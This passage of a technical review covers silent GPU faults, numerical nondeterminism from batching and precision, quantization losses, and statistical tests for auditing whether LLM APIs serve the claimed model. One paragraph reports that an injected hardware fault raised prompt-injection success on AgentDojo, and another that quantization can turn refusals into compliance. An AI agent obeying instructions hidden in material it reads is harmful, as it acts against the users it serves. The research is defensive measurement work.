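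On HomeBench, where Qwen3.6-27B controls smart-home devices, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while average output length rose by about half, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across the three benchmarks, 96% of the extra tokens came from runs with *token storms*, in which the model repeated one token until it reached the length limit. A tester looking for this kind of fault should probably check for endless repetition before measuring accuracy, because fault-free replies rarely contain it.

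On AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools, faults also produced malformed tool calls. The agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of the runs with such a call, depending on the model, typically by noticing that the call had failed and sending a corrected one. A test that scored only the final result would miss the faults in those runs. Other faults produced correctly formatted calls with the wrong content, such as an unjustified change to a transaction, which a format check would not detect.

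AgentDojo also measures *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Averaged over many random faults, the attacks' success rate hardly changed. But when Rubey and colleagues ran the whole benchmark with one particular fault, the success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The agent's score on its ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so a capability benchmark would not have revealed the fault. The researchers chose this fault because it had already let one attack through, so these results don't show the effect of a typical fault.

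### How closely injected faults resemble real defects

*ReaLM* (2025) sets out two assumptions that often justify injecting random, temporary bit flips: that permanent faults are relatively easy to detect, and that error-correcting codes handle memory faults. If both hold, the remaining concern is an occasional arithmetic error. The ByteDance studies give reason to doubt the first assumption, since standard stress tests missed most of the defective GPUs in those studies. The second is more reasonable, although Lei and colleagues did find one memory fault.

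Error correction also complicates the results for corrupted weights. Codes that correct one flipped bit would remove most single flips before the model used the value. Rubey and colleagues injected two flips for this reason, but many such codes can detect a double error without correcting it, so the fault would be reported rather than silent. Two flips also did somewhat more harm than one in Huang and colleagues' tests, where Phi's average over the 13 benchmarks was 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% with one flip in a weight and 61.9% with two.

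The pattern of errors differs as well. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of corruption. One defect in a matrix unit flipped the same bit in every value of 3 × 3 patches of the result. A defect in a cache corrupted a whole row of a matrix. A defect in an arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very large error. None of the inference studies above injected patterns like these.

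Tyagi and colleagues then replayed the patterns while training small GPT-2 models. Depending on the number format and the model's size, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, within 1% of normal. Masking evidently still occurs with some realistic faults, at least in training, where later steps can repair the damage. But the formats ranked differently than in Huang and colleagues' study. Final perplexity varied more in fp16 than in bf16, while bf16 runs of the smaller model crashed more often (26.9% against 16.7%). Which format looks safer depends partly on whether a crash counts as worse than a silently damaged model.

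Experiments that flip a single random bit probably understate the harm from a badly defective chip. On the worst machine that Ma and colleagues tested, 2.9% of attention outputs were wrong, far more than one flip would directly corrupt. Such experiments may overstate the harm from a defect that affects only low mantissa bits. The published experiments don't show which kind of defect is more common in serving.

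Averages over random faults can also mislead a tester, because a bad chip has one defect that may corrupt the same operation in similar ways for months, rather than a new random fault for each request. The Slack result models this more closely than the benchmark averages do. To find out how a particular bad chip affects customers, an operator would have to send it a broad set of requests, including the security tests that an ordinary accuracy check leaves out.

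## How numerical precision and batching change a model's outputs

A customer of a live service can send the same prompt twice at temperature zero and get two different texts, even though all the hardware and code are working as intended. A tester needs to know how large this *numerical nondeterminism* is before treating a changed reply as a sign of a fault. This problem does not arise in a fault-injection experiment, where the injected fault explains any difference between two runs.

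### Why one prompt gets different replies

A typical LLM can give different outputs for the same input because the batch size changes from run to run. Another common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions. In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines showed that this is not the cause in a typical LLM, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times produces exactly the same bits each time.

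With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums on its own. A small batch would otherwise leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each long sum into parts, gives the parts to several cores and adds up the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the order of addition can change a bf16 sum, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If a kernel adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In fp32, both orders give the same answer.

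Such small errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one bf16 run that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead. The two logits in the first run differed by about 0.125, which is one bf16 rounding step for numbers between 16 and 32, so a change in how one logit rounded could account for the different output.

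After one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

Thinking Machines measured the overall effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. The 1,000-token replies came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct for Feynman's birthplace.

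### Batch-invariant kernels

Horace He's remedy is to make the kernels *batch-invariant*, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. This requires new kernels for three of the model's operations.

- Normalization is the easiest. One core handles each token's values from start to finish, even if other cores have nothing to do.
- Matrix multiplication uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, which costs about 20% in speed compared with Nvidia's standard library.
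- Attention is harder because it sums over all the earlier tokens, and a long text is too much work for one core. Ordinary kernels choose the number of parts according to how many cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each part instead, so 1,000 cached tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. But a server that had taken 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies took 55 seconds with the kernels, and 42 seconds after He's team improved the attention kernel.

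Open-source engines adopted the idea within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the new mode. The new mode was 34% slower on average with two of the three attention kernels that SGLang supports, and up to 55% slower with the third. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

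The slowdown also affects customers who don't need identical replies. Gond and colleagues served 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. SGLang ran the whole batch through the slower kernels, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens quickly with the normal kernels, then recomputes short stretches in a fixed order. If a token differs, the engine discards everything from that point and regenerates the text. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

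vLLM offers a batch-invariant mode too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the engine's documentation, describes it as a beta feature that operators must switch on. vLLM at first supported it only on Nvidia's H- and B-series GPUs but has since added older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel.

Batch-invariant modes do not guarantee identical results in every setting. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete logits bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the logits matched in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches in vLLM's default mode, and in all 296 in its batch-invariant mode. On Gemma 3 4B, the batch-invariant mode matched in only 193 with the same attention kernel. It matched in none of the 90 comparisons in which the engine processed the prompt in pieces of different sizes. vLLM lists Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3 among its tested models, so an operator should check that list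 before relying on the mode.

In SGLang's deterministic mode with one attention kernel, the logits computed for Llama during decode matched those from a prefill of the same text in only 3 of 384 cases. Qin and colleagues say such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the developers may not have promised that decode and prefill would agree. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but is slower than vLLM or SGLang in their default modes.

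### How far scores move between healthy setups

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model.

| Model | Benchmark | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
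|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so different results on just a few problems can produce the 9.15 figure. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the spread was about one point, which is still about six times the 0.16-point drop in the earlier sample-size example.

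Reasoning models are affected more because they write much longer replies, which creates more chances for a near-tie between tokens. In bf16, the DeepSeek model's replies differed somewhere among the 12 setups on over 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in fp32. The length of its replies to the same AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 120 for Llama.

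Full fp32 inference needs twice the memory and time of bf16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 but converts them to fp32 for each calculation. LayerCast was nearly as stable as full fp32 and used 34% less memory. A tester who cannot choose the format can average the scores of many replies sampled at a higher temperature. With 64 replies to each AIME problem, the DeepSeek model's scores in bf16 varied by only about 0.4 points between setups.

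Switching between two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16, also changes replies, even on the same GPU. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the formats on six models with up to 7 billion parameters. Between 49% and 100% of replies differed, depending on the model and task. They also traced 59 arithmetic problems on which one small Llama model's replies diverged. In 30 of them, the two leading tokens were exactly tied at the point of divergence.

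Most of these differences did no harm on programming tasks. On HumanEval, only 26% of Qwen2.5-3B's programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. The differences mattered more in arithmetic. On GSM8K, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong. Du and colleagues note that a provider may serve the same model in bf16 on one replica and fp16 on another, perhaps only because of a library's default setting. They reduced the disagreement by recomputing the final layer in fp32 whenever two tokens were nearly tied, but this stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, and a busy service would normally use batches larger than eight.

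### Formats with 8 and 4 bits

Providers who quantize a model usually accept a small loss of accuracy. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so formats such as NVFP4 and MXFP4 give each small block of numbers its own scale factor. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) compares several formats on four benchmarks. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* gives these scores for simple rounding, in percent:

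| Format | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 78.9 |
| fp8 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| NVFP4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| MXFP4 | 69.5 | 73.8 | 69.5 |

Better conversion methods recovered part of the loss, raising the average to 76.1 for NVFP4 and 75.3 for MXFP4. Larger models can lose much less. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, reports that NVFP4 lowered the average over seven benchmarks by 0.6 points for its 375-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 points for its 32-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion model scored 89.6 in fp8 and 89.5 in bf16. The 7-billion model lost 1.2 points in fp8, mostly on programming and competition mathematics. The benchmarks use short prompts, and *K2-Horizon* warns that they do not establish accuracy on the longest prompts the models accept.

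The loss also depends on the task. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.8 points on GSM8K in NVFP4 but only 1.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the smaller loss was within the variation between runs. The paper therefore advises against approving a 4-bit model for mathematics or code based only on a knowledge test. *ReQAT* (2026) reports a similar difference between two mathematics tests. After further training and conversion to NVFP4, a Llama-based reasoning model scored 88.4% on GSM8K, compared with 88.5% for the original, but lost 2.6 points on 120 AIME problems. The extra training makes this an imperfect measure of the format's own effect.

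Small benchmarks can make numerical precision appear to matter when it doesn't. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper about training, a 32-billion-parameter model seemed to score 6.7 points higher on AIME 2024 in bf16 than in a 4-bit format, but the gap was only two problems on a single random seed. Over four seeds, the 4-bit version averaged 52.5% and the bf16 version 50.0%. The 95% margin of error on a 30-problem test is about ±18 points, so neither result shows which format is better.

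### Answers that flip in both directions

An unchanged average can also conceal real changes. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) imagines a model that scores 75% before and after quantization, although 15% of the answers change from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. For 100 questions, the results would be:

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
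| Original right | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) expresses the difference between the two measures in simple arithmetic. The *flip rate* is the sum of the two kinds of change, here 15 + 15 = 30%. The change in accuracy is the difference between them, here zero. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) combines them in one formula. If v of N answers flip, and a fraction g of the flips go from wrong to right, then

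new score = old score + v(2g − 1)/N

If 15 of the 30 flips are improvements, g is 0.5 and the score doesn't change. If only 12 are improvements, g is 0.4 and the score falls by six points.

The question-by-question test of Kübler and colleagues would find no degradation in this example, because the flips balance. The flip rate, far above the 1.3% they saw between identical runs, would still reveal a change. A user who asked one of the 15 questions that went wrong would also notice a change that the benchmark average did not show.

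Real flip rates are often much lower than 30%. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers yes/no questions about images. Storing it in 4 bits barely changed its accuracy but flipped 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%). Kübler and colleagues saw flip rates of up to 2.8% when only the setup changed. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different, but it suggests that a tester who looked only at right and wrong answers could mistake 4-bit storage for an ordinary hardware change in some models.

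Evidence about refusals and other safety behaviour is less direct. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites another group's finding that quantization can destroy a model's safety training while leaving accuracy and perplexity almost unchanged. This is plausible, because the first few words of a reply often decide whether the model refuses. If two possible words are almost equally likely at that point, a small numerical change could turn a refusal into compliance. Accuracy benchmarks contain few requests that a model should refuse, so they would be unlikely to reveal the change. An operator who changes the number format should therefore test refusals separately.

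### When the tester's own machines move the score

In some benchmarks, a model works as an agent on a computer that the tester provides, and that computer can change the score even if the served model behaves identically. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic experimented with Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes programming tasks inside a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Anthropic varied only this allowance and kept the Claude model, the tasks and the agent software the same.

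At the strictest setting, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the resources, the rate fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. With no limit, the rate fell to 0.5% and the score was six points higher than at the strictest setting. The extra memory made the benchmark easier by allowing the agent to install large packages and run demanding tests.

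The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another programming benchmark, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the test setups are known to match. Its engineers have also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this. If an agent has a time limit, a slow API could lower its score even if every token is correct.

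A tester who monitors an API with such a benchmark should therefore record the resources available to each run. Otherwise, a change in the tester's own cluster could look like a decline in the model. Running the benchmark at several times of day helps average out the effects of traffic.

### Recognizing a fault against this background

An exact comparison of long replies would raise constant false alarms. In the Feynman experiment, the most common version accounted for only 7.8% of the replies, so two replies from the same healthy service would differ at least 92% of the time. Comparing only the first 100 tokens would have removed this variation, but it would miss faults that appear later. A rare reply is not good evidence of a fault either, because eight in 1,000 healthy replies said "New York City".

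A tester therefore has to measure how much replies vary when nothing is wrong and look for differences beyond that range. Karvonen and colleagues set their alarm threshold using replies from setups they know to be acceptable. When they pooled A100 and H200 GPUs, the range of normal variation widened, and a small error in one model's temperature setting (1.1 instead of 1.0) became harder to detect. Each additional type of hardware a provider accepts can hide small faults in this way. Only the provider, not a customer, can avoid the problem by comparing each machine with others of the same type.

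Even a difference well outside the normal range may be intentional. *K2-Horizon* reports that moving a model from bf16 to NVFP4 lowers its average score by 0.6 to 1.1 points. That is four to seven times the drop from the hypothetical fault that affects 0.8% of requests, so any test sensitive enough to find the fault would also flag a provider's switch to the new format. Both could show up in API tests as slightly lower scores, some changed answers and shifted log-probabilities. Precision can also be both a design choice and a fault, as with the mixed formats in Anthropic's TPU code. An operator can check whether the change coincides with a planned deployment, but customers rarely have the records to do so.

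Deterministic kernels would make testing easier, because any changed bit would then have a cause other than batching. But an operator who switches them on only for tests is no longer testing the kernels that serve customers, and might miss a bug like Anthropic's top-k fault, which depended on batch size. Repeatable outputs can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that their definition of determinism allows a system to produce the wrong logits, as long as they are the same every time. A replica that loaded the wrong weights could therefore pass a repeatability test.

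## Comparing an API's outputs with a reference model

A tester can account for normal variation by collecting many replies from both an API and a reference implementation, then checking whether the two sets differ more than sets from two fault-free deployments of the same model would. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper or quantized model. Because the tests examine only the replies, a fault in the serving stack can also trigger them.

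### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues treat the problem as a *two-sample test*. The tester chooses some prompts and samples replies from the reference implementation (distribution P) and from the API (distribution Q). The null hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt, and the tester rejects it if the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

Because long replies rarely match exactly, the test uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two replies are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. A quantity called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then compares similarity within the two sets with similarity between them:

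MMD = (average within the reference set) + (average within the API set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

Suppose each reply is a four-letter word and each letter is a token. The reference implementation returns CATS, CATS and CARS, while the API returns CARS, BARS and BARS. CATS matches CARS in three positions and BARS in two.

- The three pairs within the reference set average (4 + 3 + 3)/3 = 10/3.
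- The three pairs within the API set average (3 + 3 + 4)/3 = 10/3.
- The nine pairs between the sets average 24/9 = 8/3.

The MMD is 10/3 + 10/3 − 16/3, or about 1.33. To see whether that is unusual, the tester can compute the MMD for each of the 20 ways to split the six replies into two groups of three. Four splits give 1.33 and none gives a larger value, so the p-value is 20%. The tester needs more replies before rejecting the hypothesis that the API's outputs and the reference model's come from the same distribution.

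Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts for the models to continue. They compared each full-precision (fp32) model with 4-bit, 8-bit and fp16 versions, and with one that added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing fp16 from fp32. This is unsurprising because the team sampled at temperature one, where tiny changes in probability barely alter the mix of replies.

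In summer 2024 the team applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its replies were consistent with either the full-precision or the fp16 weights. Eleven failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, one of only two providers to disclose an optimization that could change outputs, said that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

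These results are old and don't show what the same companies serve today. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints that August. Newer audits have used different methods, mostly to send fewer requests or to depend less on a reference implementation.

### Ranking replies against a local copy

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request only one reply per prompt from the API. They generate 100 replies to the same prompt on their own copy of the model and see where the API's reply ranks among them.

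The ranking uses a score for how unexpected each reply is. At every position, the local model orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' places in that order. A reply whose three tokens came 1st, 1st and 4th scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local model's replies, so the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two models differ if the ranks bunch together.

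The team tested three small models, replacing varying shares of each model's replies with replies from a quantized version. Averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, the test detected the 4-bit versions 39% to 64% of the time and beat the MMD test on all three models. Both tests mostly missed the 8-bit versions. For Gemma, the average detection rate was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

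Gao and colleagues had detected 8-bit versions with good power. The two results are compatible because the studies used different models and sampling settings. Zhu and colleagues used 100 replies of at most 30 tokens at temperature 0.5, and Gao and colleagues used 250 replies of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. A claim that a test detects quantization therefore means little without the format, the model and the number of replies.

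Zhu and colleagues also tested live services, and rejected Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita. Moving a model from an A6000 GPU to an A100 in their own laboratory did not cause significant differences, which suggests that the test tolerates at least some ordinary hardware changes.

The method requires a local copy of the model and its logits, so it works only for models with public weights. An auditor with this copy can also check a reply token by token, as Karvonen and colleagues do.

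### Watching one endpoint for changes

A tester without a reference implementation can compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the log-probabilities that an API returns to detect lasting shifts. It detected three changes in DeepSeek V3 on Fireworks between June and December 2025, three in Hermes 4 405B on Nebius between August and October, one in xAI's Grok 4, and one in GPT-4o on Azure. These examples were chosen partly because they contained changes, so they don't show how often endpoints change.

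Many APIs do not return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from much the same research group, therefore presents a method that needs only text. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token.

At temperature T, if one of two tokens leads the other by a logit difference of δ, its probability is

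1/(1 + e^(−δ/T))

When a prompt's two most likely next tokens are exactly tied, a small change to the model might give one of them a logit lead of 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge sample to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough. If one token already had a clear lead, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit for tied prompts and disappears for the rest.

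Limited numerical precision makes exact ties fairly common, although they would otherwise almost never occur, and changes in the batch then push the choice one way or the other. This method relies on the same nondeterminism that makes exact comparison unreliable. If an operator used batch-invariant kernels, testers would probably find far fewer border inputs.

To find border inputs, the tester sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each selected prompt 50 times as a baseline. Each later check sends five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 short requests.

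Chauvin and colleagues tested their border-input method on nine small models that they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise to them. They measured how often a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, the method reached 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while a version of the MMD test reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The method scored 0.87 even when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. Log-probability tracking did slightly better overall.

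The team found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints it searched. It also monitored an earlier set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one occurred because the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January 2026. Two others, both in a DeepSeek model on smaller providers, may reflect a similar replacement. The other five have no confirmed explanation.

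### Checking resellers of closed models

Developers of closed models do not publish their weights, but an auditor can still compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's official one. Two methods from 2026 do this. Both were designed to catch resellers that charge for an expensive model but serve a cheaper one.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one request to the next. The useful questions fall between these, where a model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. Fang and colleagues ask the official endpoint to propose such questions, keep those with stable answers, and ask them again to measure how often its answers change. They then send the questions to the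 reseller and count the answers that don't match the official endpoint's.

For Claude Opus 4.6, 681 questions remained, and the official endpoint gave inconsistent answers to 4.3% of them when queried repeatedly. The test allows for uncertainty in that rate and raises an alarm at a mismatch rate of roughly 8%.

In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 cases in which a model was replaced by one that was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. In audits of 11 reseller platforms, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. Seven platforms sold these models at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced versions' answers differed from the official endpoint's on about 16% of questions on average, compared with 5%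 to 8% for the higher-priced versions.

The other method asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others even when they should choose at random, and the options they pick most often differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the suspect endpoint five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. They compare the counts for each question with a chi-squared test, then combine the five p-values so that strong evidence from one question can outweigh weak evidence from the others.

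The team tested 16 models in 240 combinations of claimed and actual model. For the four claimed models it studied in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the reference answers, which later audits can reuse.

The methods differ as much in what the tester needs as in price:

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests and cost | Smallest changes detected |
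|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test, Gao and colleagues | Sample replies from a reference implementation | 200–250 replies, under $1 | 8-bit quantization in some tests; weak between fp16 and fp32 |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | Local copy of the model with logits | 100 API replies and 10,000 local ones | 4-bit quantization; mostly misses 8-bit |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Log-probabilities and an earlier baseline | Similar cost to border inputs | Slightly better than border inputs on the same benchmark |
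| Border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues | Text and an earlier baseline | 15 short requests per check, $2.20 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning |
| Knowledge questions, Fang and colleagues | Access to the official endpoint | Over 100 questions, up to $0.67 | Replacement by another model; ignores quantization |
| Choice questions, Miao and colleagues | Access to a trusted endpoint | 250 requests, up to $0.05 | Replacement by another model; some changes of settings |

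How sensitive a test should be depends on its purpose. A customer who suspects a reseller of fraud wants a test that ignores harmless differences in setup, but someone looking for a serving-stack fault may need to detect differences that small. Fang and colleagues tested nine quantized services of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, some in 4-bit formats, and all nine passed. That tolerance is useful in a fraud investigation, but it also means that a fault that did no more damage than 4-bit rounding would probably pass.

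Fang and colleagues compared the same answers question by question, which uses more of the evidence than the mismatch rate does. Four of the nine services differed from the reference at the 5% level, and two still did after a correction for nine comparisons. One of these, Novita's DeepSeek service, was labelled 8-bit, so the label alone did not explain the difference.

### What a rejection shows

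A rejection shows that two endpoints behave differently on the test's prompts, but it doesn't establish that users are worse off. Gao and colleagues found that MMD was only moderately related to differences in HumanEval accuracy, with one measure accounting for about 39% of the variation in the other. The knowledge questions measure quality even less directly. Their reference answers include wrong answers that the official model gives consistently, so an endpoint that gives the correct boiling point can count as a mismatch.

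Trivial formatting differences can also cause a test to reject an endpoint. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted the remaining characters by one position, so few of them matched under the Hamming kernel. After the team restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank test had accepted the endpoint even without the space. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a similar case at Chutes, where the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

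A different system prompt can change an API's outputs more than a fault does. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for hidden prompts on nine endpoints by comparing the provider's reported input token count with the number of tokens the auditor had sent. Five reported extra tokens. The MMD test rejected all five and the rank test rejected four, but nobody outside the providers knows whether any of them served the wrong model.

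Token counts are a useful addition because they suggest a cause. They could also expose some serving-stack bugs, such as the missing start marker that lowered Gemma 3's scores on vLLM, if the API reported the number of tokens it actually processed.

Controlled experiments confirm that these tests are sensitive to settings. Miao and colleagues changed the configuration of four endpoints without changing the model. Instructions such as "answer in lower case" or a request for JSON output led their test to reject DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time. Fang and colleagues ran the MMD test on five unchanged models under various system prompts and temperatures, and it raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials. Their own test raised none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the MMD test, which assumes that the API and the reference model use the same settings, but an outsider often cannot confirm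 that they do.

A rejection is therefore a reason to investigate. Testers can first rule out formatting as the cause, then settings and hidden prompts, before asking the provider about planned changes. Miao and colleagues say that their test alone cannot determine whether a discrepancy comes from a different model, added tools or another change in the serving stack.

For closed models, the reference may itself be faulty. Comparing a reseller with Anthropic's official API can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the reseller passes requests on to Anthropic, a fault in Anthropic's servers would affect both sides and the test would find no difference. Customers of the official API usually have no trusted copy to compare it with, so they can test only whether the service has changed.

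If a fault is already present when the tester collects the baseline, the baseline will include it, and repairing the fault may set off the alarm. Official endpoints also change for ordinary reasons. When Fang and colleagues repeated their questions in September 2026, 16.5% of the official GLM-5 endpoint's answers differed from its March answers, up from 4.2%. An auditor still using the March answers as a baseline could have accused an honest reseller.

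Comparing platforms that serve the same closed model partly solves this problem. Fang and colleagues sent the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five routes and found similar mismatch rates, from 5.75% to 6.44%. In August 2025, Anthropic's misrouting was far more common on its own API than on Vertex AI, so a large enough comparison between the two might have revealed a difference. Comparing platforms would not reveal a fault in the model's weights or in software that all the platforms shared.

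### Faults that affect only some requests

Most of these experiments alter the model for every request. Chauvin and colleagues cite Anthropic's misrouting as a reason to monitor APIs, but their own benchmark uses permanent changes to a model's weights. A defective replica or a routing bug may affect fewer than one request in a hundred, in which case the bound for rare faults applies to every method here.

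Three of the teams varied the share of affected requests by mixing in replies from another model or a quantized version. None tested an intermittent hardware or serving-stack fault.

- Zhu and colleagues report average detection rates over all shares. An average of 64%, their result for 4-bit Llama, is what a test would achieve if it missed every share below about a third and caught every larger one.
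- Fang and colleagues simulated partial routing with stored answers. With two rounds of questions, they detected a much cheaper model 95% of the time once it answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes closer in quality, the share had to be 22% to 55%.
- Miao and colleagues estimated the share in simulations. With 2,500 requests per audit, the typical error was just under two percentage points, more than twice the 0.8% of requests that Anthropic misrouted at first.

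Anthropic's misrouting affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, which barely reaches the range in which Fang and colleagues succeeded, and they were trying to detect an entirely different model. For Claude Opus 4.6, a fault would have to ruin about 4% of the answers to have even a 50% chance of triggering their ordinary test.

The tests combine evidence in ways that make rare faults harder to find. Suppose a fault puts a Thai character into an English reply, and the reference model ranks that token 5,000th. The reply will probably rank above all 100 local replies in the rank test, but so will about one healthy reply in 100. The rank doesn't show that the faulty reply was almost impossible rather than just unusual. Border inputs have a similar weakness in practice. One strange token among 15 replies can move the average difference by at most 0.07, and Chauvin and colleagues required that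 difference to exceed 0.5. They also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so they would have missed the output corruption that affected Claude Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August.

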